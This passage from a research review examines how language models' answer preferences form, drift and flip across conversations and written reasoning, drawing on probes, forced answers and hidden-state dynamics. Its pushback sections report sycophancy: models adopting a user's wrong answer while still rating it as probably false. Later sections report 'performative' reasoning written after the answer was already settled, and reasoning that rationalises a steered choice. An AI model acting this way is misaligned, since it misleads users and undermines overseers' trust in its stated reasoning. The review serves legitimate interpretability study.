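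When models played ten games in one conversation and were told after each one whether their answer was correct, they gave the last letter even more weight. On average, they gave less probability to the correct answer but became more confident in their choices.

### Whether direct answers use a running tally

In direct answers, later letters count more than earlier ones, so the model can't be answering from an exact tally kept in its state, which would weight all letters equally. It may still keep a tally, because two other arrangements would also give later letters more weight.

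The tally could leak, with each turn keeping only a fraction λ of the previous value, so that *z*ᵢ = λ*z*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ. A letter that appeared *k* turns before the end then has a weight of λ^*k*. With λ = 0.9, this weight is 0.35 after ten turns and 0.12 after twenty. Alternatively, the model could keep a correct tally but use it incorrectly, for example because the last letter also affects the answer directly.

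Attention patterns don't establish whether the models keep a running tally of the letters. In direct answers, the final position attended most to the latest letter, but a tally would also be most up to date there. After written reasoning, attention to the original letters was still concentrated at the two ends of the series, although the weights had become nearly equal. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote down counts, and the final position attended partly to those counts. This suggests that reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack. But Xue and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, did not probe the internal states for a tally, and say that one could exist. Their largest model uses 12 billion parameters per token, so larger ones may behave differently.

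Two studies of other counting tasks examined the models' internal states. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear readout recovered the running count from the final prompt token at every tested depth of six models. Shifting the count at every item's position moved the answer in three of them, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. For counts beyond the range a model could handle, early layers still contained a rough signal of the count's size, but later layers didn't turn it into a correct answer. So at least some models carry a count without written reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the count is missing.

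*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested the written counts by moving the internal state for one item in a list to the position of the item before it. When this made a model skip ahead, the model continued to the correct following item in 44 of 45 trials without further intervention. These states therefore guide the next step of the count, which attention patterns alone could not show.

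A model might also work out the result only when it needs it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used descriptions of objects moving in and out of boxes, followed by a question about one box. Probes on CodeLlama-13B found no sign that the last position steps through the box's successive contents from layer to layer. The model seems to process the changes in parallel once it reaches the question. If letter counting works similarly, there may be no preference for one letter before the final turn, and so nothing that could drift during the conversation.

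### Representations that reverse during a conversation

In a conversation, new text can also change what the model's states encode about a statement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on basic science questions to tell factual answers from false ones, using the state at the word "Yes" or "No". Then they asked further questions at different points in a conversation and computed a *factuality score*, the sum over questions of

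φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)

where φ is the probe's log-odds that an answer is factual. A positive score means that the probe still ranks the answers correctly, and a negative score means that it ranks them the wrong way round.

In the first conversation, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of reversed answers followed. The announcement removed much of the separation between factual and false answers, and the examples then reversed it. Measured turn by turn, the change was fast but took more than one step.

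This probe might have detected which answer the model was expected to give rather than which one was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to work on both. They applied it to a conversation about whether the model is conscious and to one in which the model describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the score for questions on the conversation's topic became negative again, while the score for general science questions stayed positive. The model's answers also changed, with its accuracy on questions about chakras falling from 78% to zero.

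The most abrupt changes came from a scripted argument in which the model played both sides, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the score swung back and forth with each change of speaker. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid a large part of the reversal. Gradual accumulation of evidence wouldn't produce such swings, because one message would have little effect against everything before it. Lampinen and colleagues think the states follow the role the model is currently playing. In support of this, science fiction stories on similar topics changed the scores much less.

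The effect was weaker in the 12B version of the model and nearly absent in the 4B version. The effect also changed the results of interventions. A vector that made the model say "yes" more often in an empty context made it say "yes" less often after the chakra conversation.

These measurements give one reading per turn or message, summed over many questions, so they can't show whether a shift within a message was abrupt or gradual. Lampinen and colleagues also recorded the model's internal states after the answer word was already in the prompt, so the score shows how the model represents both possible answers, not which one it is about to give.

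Other conversations show slower change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters moved from their usual assistant persona, averaging their internal states over each reply. The models often moved away from the persona over many turns in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed near it in conversations about coding. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) used probes to track one model's internal states while another model tried to persuade it. With a trained persuader, the probe readings rose from near −1 to about +0.7 by the middle of the conversation. Within two or three turns, the readings in conversations that ended in agreement differed from those in the others. The curves in both papers look like gradual drift, but averaging over tokens or conversations would smooth out any jumps.

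### When a user pushes back

A user who disagrees may offer a different answer or only express doubt. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately on 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. Further requests up to the fifth turn corrected only two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Evidently, repeated requests don't add up the way examples do in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, and the content of a message matters far more than the number of messages.

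Tran also trained a probe to predict whether a first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged to later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it kept a wrong one, so a rise doesn't mean the model is getting closer to the truth. On new questions, this pattern didn't hold in four of the other five models. Another measure is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its own answer is true. When the model replaced a correct answer with a user's wrong suggestion, this probability dropped by an average of 0.85. The model had adopted the suggestion in a single turn but still rated it as probably false.

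How easily an answer flips depends partly on how close it was to a tie. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about 760,000 times on eleven models, each time with and without one line of pushback. The line's effect was several times larger near a model's decision boundary, but questions on which the model had been certain made up about half of the total effect in the most affected cases. A single message can evidently shift the margin between answers a long way, so near-ties explain flips under pushback much less well than they explain flips in compressed models.

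How quickly a model changes its position also depends on the form of the conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge model rated a model's position after each of five turns. The position changed at some point in nearly 70% of 289 conversations. Models tended to concede in the first turn when the user argued a case, but often started out neutral and gave in over several turns when the user asked directly for their opinion.

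A user's stated opinion takes effect inside the network before the answer forms. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used four-option questions that a model answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. At each layer, they replaced the state at the last position with the state from the prompt without the opinion, and measured how far this restored the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement began to help around layer 12. In a control without any opinion, they swapped the letters of two options so that the correct letter changed. In this case, the replacement had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on. The opinion therefore reaches the last position over several layers, while the answer letter appears there more abruptly.

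When the prompt included the user's opinion, the logit lens showed all four answer letters near 25% until layer 16, after which the user's option rose. The correct answer did not take an early lead and then lose it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports the same pattern with a similar layer-by-layer measure. Adding the opinion to a prompt can therefore change the model's answer even if the preferred answer never switches between layers, with or without the opinion.

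Doubt that offers no alternative answer works differently from a stated opinion. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppress it. If so, this kind of pushback lowers the model's preference for its original answer without favoring a particular replacement.

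In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of a jump. They placed a persuasive passage or a neutral sentence before the options and found a few attention heads that largely determine the answer. In a Llama-3 model, the main head is in layer 17, where the letter also appeared in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Its outputs form four clusters, one per option. When persuasion succeeds, the output for that question moves from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's cluster. Sun and colleagues call this a sharp jump between the vertices of a tetrahedron.

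The clusters are a real finding, but the jump between them is less certain because the comparison has only two points per question, one without persuasion and one with it. The head could produce states in between, since its output is an attention-weighted average of what it copies from earlier positions. If its attention were split evenly between B and C, the output would lie about halfway between those two clusters.

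Sun and colleagues also found a single direction in the model's internal states at the answer options that largely controls which option the head attends to. Attention weights come from a softmax, so even a steady change along that direction would shift attention sharply when two options are nearly tied. Testing the model on passages that range from weakly to strongly persuasive would show whether real text ever leaves the head near such a tie.

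## When the answer settles during written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing produces the text that moves its own preference, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the context for the next. In the conversations and lists of examples described so far, that text came from someone else. The model's preference may settle long before it states an answer, or it may switch several times first. Researchers have three main ways to find out which happens, and they measure slightly different things.

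### Three ways to read a preference early

*Finite-answer scoring* takes a point in the reasoning and computes how probable each possible answer would be if the model gave it right there. Zhang and colleagues score whole closing lines, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". The score of a line *y* is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

*S*(*y*) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | the text so far, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

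and the margin is the difference between the two scores. The scored lines never enter the reasoning, so the run itself stays undisturbed. The method does assume that the ratio between two answers is meaningful even when the model is unlikely to give either of them next. In the middle of a sum, one closing line might have a probability of one in a billion and the other one in ten billion. The margin is then 2.3 nats, although the model was about to write a digit.

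*Forced answering* cuts the reasoning off, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening of an answer, and lets the model fill in the rest. This makes an answer the natural thing to write next, but the added words can change what the method is supposed to measure. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) points out that they push the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. Processing the added words also gives the model a chance to work out an answer it didn't have before.

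In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with forced answers. In two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, these answers matched the eventual answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first. The researchers suspect that the interrupted model relies too heavily on whatever calculation is in progress.

Probes also don't disturb the run, but they need labelled training data and can detect something other than a preference. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this at the token just before a model named a wrong candidate. Probes trained to predict the next candidate named were right 96.6% of the time, while probes trained to predict the final answer from the same states were right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. In an exploratory test, replacing the state at such a point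 with one from before another candidate's name made the model name that other candidate in 70% of cases, but changed the eventual answer in only 0.5%.

### A commitment time measured in tokens

Zhang and colleagues used simple arithmetic so that they could tell exactly when the answer appears. In the basic task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct determines whether the sum of four numbers is even. It fills in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict ("yes" or "no"). Other versions reword the prompt, replace "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", or have the model determine whether *a* + *b* is greater than *c* + *d*.

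They write δ for the margin of "yes" over "no". The *answer onset* is the first token at which a program can extract the verdict from the text, and the *commitment time* is

τ = the earliest *t* before onset at which the preferred answer is the final one, |δₜ| ≥ γ, and the preference doesn't switch again before onset

The main results use γ = 2, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.88. The *lead* is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the onset.

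| Task | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean number of sign changes in δ | Mean lead in a stricter replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 (right answers only) | 1.6 | 13.7 |

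The paper's main finding is mean leads of 17 to 31 tokens, but on the even-or-odd tasks a lead of about 10 tokens, the approximate median, is more typical. The replication controlled the output format more tightly and found even shorter leads on those tasks. In the original template, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, a few tokens before the verdict. If the stricter template keeps that line, a lead of three to five tokens could mean that the preference settles only after the model has written the answer in another form.

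The comparison task gives better evidence of early settling. The preference settles about five tokens into the response on average, before the model has done much of the arithmetic, perhaps because a rough estimate is often enough to tell which pair is larger. Ten of the 64 answers were wrong, and in eight of those the model had settled on its wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before stating it.

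A threshold such as γ marks a single moment of commitment even on a steadily rising curve, but varying γ shows roughly how steep the curve is. If δ rose by 0.2 nats with every token, raising γ from 2 to 8 would delay commitment by 30 tokens. In the three even-or-odd tasks, the average delay was only 1 to 4 tokens, so the curve is steep at the final crossing even in log-odds. In the comparison task, the delay was about 10 tokens.

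The definition also depends on hindsight, because it requires that the preference never switches again. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that an observer could apply during the run, which was to stop as soon as |δ| reaches 2 and the last three available signs agree. On the even-or-odd tasks, this rule stopped almost immediately and predicted the final answer 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. A margin of 2 nats early in the response is therefore a poor predictor of the final answer. In the stricter replication, rules tuned on other runs were right 90% to 100% of the time, but most of these rules had to wait until about two thirds of the way through the response. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes the same problem in longer reasoning, where confidence can be briefly high before the model has converged. Its method waits until the forced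 answer agrees over several steps.

### Reading and moving the preference inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal states contain δ. A linear readout of the state at the latest token, after layer 21 of 36, predicted δ on new runs of the same task with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. The commitment times calculated from this readout were off by 4 to 7 tokens on average, a large error given that the median lead is about 10 tokens.

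The readout depended on the prompt. When it was trained on two versions of the even-or-odd task and tested on the third, the correlation was 0.77 for the basic version and 0.73 for the "affirmative" and "negative" version, but only 0.44 for the reworded prompt. Training on all three versions brought the correlations back to about 0.94 or more. The states therefore contain the preference in every version, but partly in different directions.

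Progress through the template is another possible source of error, because δ tends to grow as the verdict approaches. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to split each state into one part that predicts δ and another that predicts progress. The separation was incomplete, since the progress part still predicted δ with correlations of 0.40 to 0.72, though the δ part always predicted it better.

Steering along the readout's direction barely affected the answer. At the highest strength, 68% of the states moved the intended way, but the average shift was only 0.12 nats, compared with an average margin of 2.6 nats. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of states, and none of the written answers changed. A shift of less than a twentieth of the margin would be expected to change few answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger movement along this direction would change the answer.

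Choices about using tools seem easier to change. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that could detect whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations along the direction that represents this decision changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

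### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

Boppana and colleagues studied longer and freer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared probes and forced answers with a monitor, another language model that reads the reasoning so far and reports which option, if any, the reasoning model has settled on.

A linear probe on single tokens failed almost completely. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it identified the final answer 32% of the time, where guessing gives about 28%. An *attention probe* reached 88%. In its simplest form, this kind of probe scores option *k* as

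*s*_k = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*w*_k · *h*ⱼ), with *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *h*ᵢ)

where *h*ⱼ is the state at token *j*. Training sets both *w*_k, which reads the answer, and *q*, which decides how much each token counts. The probe can therefore find the few tokens that carry the answer, wherever they are. When Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, it reached only 28%, so it doesn't simply learn the task by itself.

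This result seems to conflict with the linear readout of Zhang and colleagues, which needed only the latest token. But that readout worked within one short template, where the same kind of token always appears at the same stage. In free reasoning, the preference seems to be spread over earlier positions, and the latest state may contain little of it. Researchers looking for jumps could therefore miss the preference altogether if they trace only the latest states. If they use an attention probe instead, its output can change abruptly when a single new token gets a large weight.

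On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched it only later. In one example, the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 began to reason. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. The monitor was later partly because it was instructed not to solve the question itself and to give no answer when in doubt.

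On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of improvement for the probe and the monitor differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the datasets. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so they could understate the model's certainty on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answers need no training and showed the same gradual rise. Because these curves average over questions, they can't show whether the model's preference on a single question drifted or jumped.

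A probe might also predict the final answer by detecting the correct one, since strong models usually answer correctly. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this in Qwen3-8B with the same type of probe. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. It also predicted the final answer well above its baseline before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, however, a weaker probe given only the last 64 tokens was close to its baseline a quarter of the way through the reasoning, so how early the answer can be read depends on both the model and the probe.

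### Whether backtracking marks a change in preference

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then took the responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish and compared them with all the others.

Turning points are about twice as common when the model is less certain, but confident responses also contain many. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, there were 0.020 turning points per step in the consistently confident responses and 0.045 in the others. In GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. These differences are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests, since it says turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The second group also includes every response that was not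 consistently confident, whether or not it contained a large shift.

It is much less clear whether turning points coincide with changes in preference. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between two steps, and looked for turning points within the next ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. On both tests, shifts were hardly more common after turning points than elsewhere.

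The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. Boppana and colleagues write in the main text that turning points tend to come before shifts. In an appendix, they report the opposite order on MMLU-Redux, where reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts and occurred in 35% of stretches without a shift. They also report there that turning points were less likely after a shift on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the size of the shift or the length of the window also changed the results substantially. They conclude that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models.

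The twofold difference could arise even if shifts and turning points were not linked in time. Suppose half of all stretches come from uncertain responses, where 20% of stretches contain a shift and 50% contain a turning point, independently of each other. The other half come from confident responses, where no stretch contains a shift and 10% contain a turning point. In the pooled data, turning points occur in 50% of the stretches with a shift but only 28% of those without. Comparing stretches within the same response would remove this effect.

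Individual examples show the written reasoning and the probe's reading changing together. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% while DeepSeek-R1 was applying Python 2 rules. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed.

### Short-lived flips and lasting switches

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace and counted how often the answer changed within each trace. In a *short-lived flip*, the answer changes for at most three sentences and then changes back. To isolate lasting switches, they smoothed each series of answers with a rule called *hold-for-k*, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared *k* times in a row.

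The invented series C, C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D contains three switches, one of which starts a short-lived flip. With *k* = 3, the smoothed series stays at C until the third D, so it has only one switch, which comes two sentences late. Flips can overlap under the paper's formula, so C, B, C, B, C contains three of them.

The table gives the range of averages across five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

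| Task | Short-lived flips per trace | Switches before smoothing | Switches after smoothing | Traces with no switch after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.0–2.3 | 2.2–4.3 | 0.4–0.8 | 59–73% |
| Numerical answers | 3.4–5.8 | 6.8–13.8 | 1.1–2.7 | 13–38% |
| Search queries | 0.1–0.4 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.0–0.4 | 63–100% |
| Choice of a tool | 0.0–0.4 | 0.0–0.8 | 0.0–0.1 | 96–100% |

Datta and colleagues report about three flips per trace, which is roughly the average of the first two rows, but those rows differ a lot. They also report that Qwen3-4B changes its answer in only 32% of queries, but that figure also combines very different tasks and seems to count only lasting switches. On numerical questions alone, the same model made a lasting switch in more than three quarters of the traces.

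Smoothing removed 71% to 84% of the switches on multiple-choice and numerical questions. It also made the answer seem to settle earlier, because a brief flip near the end no longer counted as the last switch. In Qwen3-4B, the share of the reasoning that came after the last switch rose from 36% to 43% on multiple-choice questions and from 43% to 52% on numerical questions.

Datta and colleagues treat the short flips as local instability. Near-ties could explain many of these flips, as they do in compressed models, because the recorded answer on multiple-choice and numerical questions is the most probable one (although the paper also lists a sampling temperature for this step). The paper counts answer changes but doesn't report how far the margin moved.

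Forced answering probably creates some of the flips seen on numerical questions, because a model interrupted halfway through a calculation may write down the number it has just computed. In an example from Scalena and colleagues, a model's forced answer was 21, a value it then used to reach the final answer, 70. Flips are less common in multiple choice, possibly because a partial result usually isn't one of the options.

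Some temporary answers look like real candidates. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues found that confident intermediate answers had an average probability of 0.69, and that separate attempts at the same problem shared most of them. Partial results would also recur across attempts, so this evidence is suggestive at best. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons through repeated internal updates and can produce option probabilities after each one, so its reasoning doesn't have to be interrupted to get an answer. In 32% of cases the model moved toward one option and then abandoned it, which improved its accuracy, so reversals are not just a product of forced answers.

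### How much a single sentence changes

The clearest evidence that answers settle abruptly comes from Scalena and colleagues, who tracked the probability of the forced answer sentence by sentence. In 3,119 mathematics traces from GPT-OSS-20B, most probabilities lay near their starting or final level, with few in between. In the median trace, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the *commitment boundary*.

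Measuring the change in probability makes it look more abrupt, but that can't explain all of the abruptness. If there were only two answers and every sentence added the same amount to the margin, a ratio of 4.6 would require each sentence to add about 3.4 nats. So one sentence moves the preference a long way. The change may still be spread over many tokens within that sentence, but Scalena and colleagues did not measure at a finer scale.

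Their selection of traces also favors large changes. They kept only traces in which the model answered incorrectly without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This leaves out traces where the answer was settled from the start, which make up more than half of the multiple-choice traces in Datta and colleagues' study. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) offers a way to classify every trace. Its method is to have the model continue repeatedly from each step and record how often the model reaches the reference answer. A rise in that rate counts as sudden if one step accounts for at least half of it, and as gradual otherwise.

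The commitment boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma model and 43% to 68% of the way through in GPT-OSS-20B. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the halfway mark. Datta and colleagues counted repeated reversals, which are compatible with this result if most of them happen before the boundary. On GPQA-Diamond, where the averages of Boppana and colleagues rise smoothly, Datta and colleagues found 10.9 switches per trace before smoothing and 1.5 after. The models differ, but these traces look more like wavering followed by a lasting switch than a steady drift.

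Models often settle on an answer early when they can answer without much calculation. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that an immediate forced answer matched the model's usual reasoned answer 67% of the time. In step-by-step arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models reach a stable commitment late and that an early correct answer often doesn't last. That study counts a model as committed at a correct forced answer only if every later forced answer is also correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead places commitment at the first correct forced answer, so it would date commitment earlier in any trace where a wrong forced answer follows a correct one.

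A settled answer can be wrong. Datta and colleagues also tested Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and found no lasting switch in 49% of the traces, although accuracy was only 5%. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored the options at five points in reasoning about images, using only questions the model got wrong. On average, the correct option scored slightly higher at the start, but the wrong one was ahead by the end of the first quarter and stayed ahead.

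Text written after the preference has settled usually has little effect on the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. But the later text can still affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers after the commitment boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to hard mathematics problems, 28% of the answers changed.

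## What hidden states do when a model changes its mind

The margin shows only which option is ahead. The rest of the hidden state also changes as a model reasons, and researchers have looked for signs that it changes differently when the model switches preference than at an ordinary step in the text.

### Clusters of sentences in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues searched for such signs in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using the grid world mentioned at the start. The model sees a 9 × 9 map and has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, choosing one of four moves at a time. Over 1,276 decisions, the move it gave when forced to answer changed an average of six times per decision before settling.

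For each of the 153,622 sentences in the reasoning, the researchers averaged the states of the sentence's tokens after layer 15. They reduced these averages to 100 principal components and sorted them into 12 clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The algorithm had no information about the moves or the meaning of the sentences.

About 4.6% of the sentences contained a change in the preferred move. Four clusters were more common in these sentences than expected by chance, which Okcu and colleagues estimated by shuffling the changes among the sentences of the same decision. In the table, a move is "best" if it lies on a shortest route.

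| Cluster | Any change | From a best move to a worse one | From a worse move to a best one | Share of commitment sentences | Share of sentences at matched positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 1.65× | 2.07× | 1.77× | not reported | not reported |
| C10 | 1.64× | 1.48× | 1.59× | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| C9 | 1.41× | 1.45× | 1.44× | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| C5 | 1.33× | 1.26× | 1.35× | 15.1% | 13.5% |

The same clusters appear whether the preference improves or gets worse, so they don't specifically mark the correction of a mistake.

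Corrected beliefs about the surroundings explain few of the changes. At 7,084 points in 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. At least one answer became correct or incorrect in only 14 of the 682 changes of preference. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. But these questions don't cover the route, so a model could detect that a path leads to a dead end without changing any of the six answers.

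### Revision or uncertainty

Okcu and colleagues suggest that the four clusters reflect the revision of decisions in general. For C5 and C6, position in the reasoning may be enough to explain the result, because both clusters become much rarer after commitment and changes of preference also happen mostly early. Shuffling across the whole decision doesn't correct for this.

The last two columns of the table provide a better control by comparing commitment with sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. In this study, commitment is the point where the final preference begins, so it is also the last change of preference, if there was one. C10 is more than twice as common at commitment as in the comparison sentences, C9 is somewhat more common, and C5 hardly differs. C10 is therefore the best candidate for a revision state.

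It could still just correlate with uncertainty. Preferences change most easily near a tie, so any state typical of near-ties will be more common at changes in both directions, even if it has nothing to do with revision. To separate revision from uncertainty, researchers would have to compare sentences with and without a change, matched for position and margin. Okcu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

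A study of larger models gives some support to the uncertainty explanation. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined sentences in which three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, and computed a confidence direction from the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings. They then computed a second direction from the difference between the states for final proposals and those for earlier proposals, where the model had kept reasoning.

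Adding the confidence direction at a proposal lowered the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. The direction also moved the stated confidence by 4.3 to 6.1 points between its positive and negative settings, so low confidence can cause a model to reconsider. The direction that separates stopping from continuing was nearly perpendicular to the confidence direction and had about the same effect on these words, but it moved the stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

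This evidence concerns reconsidering, which only occasionally leads to a new answer. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed just one distinct answer, though it did so five to nine times on average. Cheng and colleagues also caution that steering along a direction doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it.

### Drift, noise and hidden regimes

Clusters describe where states lie. Carson and Reisizadeh's *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* describes how they move from sentence to sentence, using eight models and, according to its abstract, seven benchmarks (the text lists eight). Its continuous equation, given earlier, combines a trend with random movement, and both depend on a hidden regime *Z*. The version fitted to the data works in steps of one sentence:

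*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *V*(*M*_Z*V*ᵀ*h*ₜ + *b*_Z) + ε

Here *h*ₜ is the final-layer state at the end of sentence *t*. Multiplying it by *V*ᵀ reduces it to 40 coordinates, which account for about half the variance. The matrix *M*_Z and the offset *b*_Z turn these coordinates into an expected movement, and *V* maps that movement back to the full space. ε is random noise whose spread depends on the regime. The regime switches from *i* to *j* with a fixed probability *T*ᵢⱼ.

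The state can change gradually even when the regime switches suddenly. Suppose the state is a single number, *M* is −0.5 in both regimes, and *b* is 1 in the first regime and −1 in the second. Without noise, the state moves toward 2 in the first regime and toward −2 in the second. If the regime switches while the state is at 2, the state moves to 0, −1, −1.5 and −1.75 over the next four sentences.

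The fixed switching probabilities also limit this model's use for studying early warning signs of a switch. The model assumes that, within a regime, a switch is equally likely wherever the state is, so it cannot represent a switch becoming more likely as the state approaches a boundary.

### Whether switching beats a continuous model

The model with four regimes predicted the next state with an *R*² of 0.74 on held-out data, compared with 0.58 for one regime in the same 40 dimensions. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.68 for the four-regime model.) Switching therefore predicts better than a single linear rule, but this is a weak test because a smooth, curved rule can also look like several linear ones.

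The paper's own analogy illustrates the problem. It compares reasoning to a particle in a landscape with two valleys. In the simplest case, the particle's position *x* follows

d*x* = (*x* − *x*³) d*t* + noise

This is one continuous rule with no hidden regime. Near *x* = 1 it is almost the linear rule −2(*x* − 1), and near *x* = −1 it is almost −2(*x* + 1). If the noise is weak, the particle stays in one valley for a long time and occasionally crosses to the other, passing through every point in between. Although the rule never changes, a switching model with two linear regimes would fit these data much better than one linear rule.

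Carson and Reisizadeh also removed small movements before fitting, which favours regimes by discarding some of the evidence for slow drift. The remaining 40,000 transitions come from about 9,800 reasoning traces, or roughly four per trace, so there is little chance to see a regime persist.

The paper compares switching with a nonlinear alternative only in a case study, in which misleading prompts pushed two models toward false claims. Switching among three regimes gave an *R*² of 0.72 and 0.69 for the two models. A recurrent neural network, which has no separate regimes, reached 0.48 and 0.46 in the paper's table, but 0.57 to 0.58 in its text. This is the paper's best evidence that switching adds something, but one small network trained on about 3,000 traces doesn't represent all smooth models.

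In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested similar regimes more thoroughly. Prediction improved when they used a few regimes instead of one, then levelled off as they added more. It got much worse when they randomly reassigned the regimes to sentences, and the advantage over a linear model disappeared when they shuffled the order of the sentences. These controls show that the order of the states matters and that different stretches of reasoning follow different rules. The curved rule in the two-valley example would also pass both tests.

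The persistence in the title isn't consistent across models either. From one sentence to the next, the regime stayed the same 82% of the time in a reasoning version of Llama-8B, compared with 70% in the base model. For Qwen-14B, it stayed the same 77% of the time in the reasoning version and 78% in the base model.

Neither study tests whether regimes switch when the model's preferred answer changes. Harrasse and colleagues found that their regimes correspond partly to stages of reasoning, so a switch might mean that the model has moved from setting up a problem to calculating, without changing its preferred answer.

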